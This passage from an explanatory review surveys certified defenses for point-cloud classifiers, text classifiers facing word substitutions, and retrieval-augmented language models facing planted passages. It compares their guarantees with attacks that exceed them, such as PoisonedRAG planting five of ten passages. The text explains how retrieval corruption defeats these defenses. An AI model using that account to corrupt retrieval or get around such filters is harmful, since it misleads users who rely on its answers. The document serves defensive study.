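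PointCert's certified accuracy on ModelNet40 was 79% when an attacker could add, delete or move 50 points in any combination. PointGuard's was 0% in the same test, but this depends on its subset size of 256 points, which the researchers chose to give both methods similar accuracy without an attack. About 73% of such subsets would contain at least one of 50 moved points, so no lead in the vote among subsets could be large enough for a guarantee.

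Splitting works better on point clouds than on graphs because the points on an object's surface are largely redundant, so a classifier can learn to recognise a chair from 25 scattered points. In a citation graph, a GNN can't recover a paper's missing citations from other papers' links.

Neither method protects against an attack that moves every point slightly, and the early shifting attacks moved nearly all of them. Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, propose a guarantee based on how far points move instead of how many move. They group points by whether each contributes mainly to the object's overall shape or to fine detail, classify overlapping groups separately and take a vote. They argue that small shifts change these groups only gradually, which lets them calculate how far points can move without changing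 the classification.

### Bounding every choice of words

A sentence has too many possible combinations of synonyms to check one by one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace each word of a text with any of up to eight similar words. The median film review in their tests had $10^{31}$ possible versions.

Their method uses intervals instead of votes. It finds the lowest and highest values that the permitted replacements can give each number representing a word, then calculates the resulting limits at each layer of the network. If one number lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.2, twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.4 and 1.1. If the lower limit on the correct class's final score is above the upper limit on every other class's score, no permitted choice of words can change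 the answer.

The intervals widen from layer to layer because they include combinations that no real sentence produces. For an ordinarily trained network, they certified only 0.1% of film reviews. Training the network to keep its worst-case bound low raised certified accuracy to 74.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. A search for damaging replacements reduced this network's accuracy only to 75.0%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best certified accuracy was 72.7% when only the second sentence could be altered.

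A simpler defence would treat all similar words as the same word, but long chains of similar words can link words with very different meanings. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this defence would merge 19,122 of them, including "good" and "terrible".

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) returned to voting. It makes random word substitutions and combines the model's answers, so it needs no access to the model's internal calculations and works with BERT. The paper reported better certified results than earlier methods on film and product reviews. But neither guarantee covers added text, so neither would stop AddSent.

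### Answering from one passage at a time

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which protects against planted passages. The language model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. For multiple-choice questions, the system then takes a vote among these answers.

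Free-form answers are harder to combine because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Everest" are different strings of words. One version of RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the rare ones and asks the model to answer from the rest. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword has to appear in at least two answers, so the method drops "Fuji" if it appears only in the planted passage's answer. The attacker can still keep a keyword that appears in just one genuine answer from being discarded by repeating it. To certify a question, RobustRAG therefore tries every combination of such keywords and checks that the final answer is always correct. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word when it reads each passage separately, so a planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

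The table gives accuracy in per cent when the system retrieves ten passages and an attacker may plant one of them. The ranges cover two 7-billion-parameter models and, for short answers, both ways of combining the answers. Each test had 100 questions.

| Questions | No attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81 | **69–71** |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71 | 31–38 |
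| Natural Questions, short answers | 53–62 | 26–36 |

The certified figures for short answers may be far below the true worst-case accuracy. With one of the models, keyword counting had a certified accuracy of 38% on RealtimeQA but scored 72% under the PoisonedRAG attack, so the true worst case is somewhere between the two. Certification also needs clean passages and the correct answer, so it can be used to measure a system in advance but not to check whether a particular answer is safe for a user.

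Majority voting without a certificate can still fail often. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested a defense that answers from each passage separately and takes a majority vote. The defense reduced an attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages, and to 31.4% with ten.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, aim for a guarantee against a larger number of planted passages. Their filter measures how each passage changes a model's internal state and removes the outliers. They prove that only genuine passages remain if these form a majority and if planted passages affect the model differently enough. The filter also kept attack success low against attackers who knew how it worked. But whether planted passages differ enough depends on what the attacker writes, so a defender can't confirm that condition for an unknown attack.

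### Changes outside the budget

An attacker can exceed the budget that a proof assumes, and each guarantee does not cover at least one attack that researchers have already carried out.

| Guarantee | Changes covered | An attack outside the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gosch, Chen and colleagues | Links and labels changed before training | Rewriting a node's text |
| PointGuard and PointCert | A few points added, deleted or moved | Shifting every point slightly |
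| Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues | Words replaced from a fixed list | Adding a sentence, as AddSent does |
| RobustRAG, as tested in the table above | One planted passage in ten | Planting five passages, as PoisonedRAG does |

RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero if five of the ten retrieved passages are planted, because the genuine passages no longer outnumber them. Xiang, Wu and colleagues consider it realistic to assume a small number of planted passages in web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results, though this is less certain for questions that few websites cover.

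A budget can also be too large. A guarantee against 400 link changes anywhere in a graph includes the case where all 400 affect one paper with four citations. On the artificial graphs, far fewer changes were enough to alter a node's correct class. If the 400 changes alter the paper's correct class, the model is provably over-robust, because its prediction is guaranteed to stay the same when it should change. Limiting the changes at each node, as LR-BCD does, would make the guarantee more meaningful and perhaps easier to prove.
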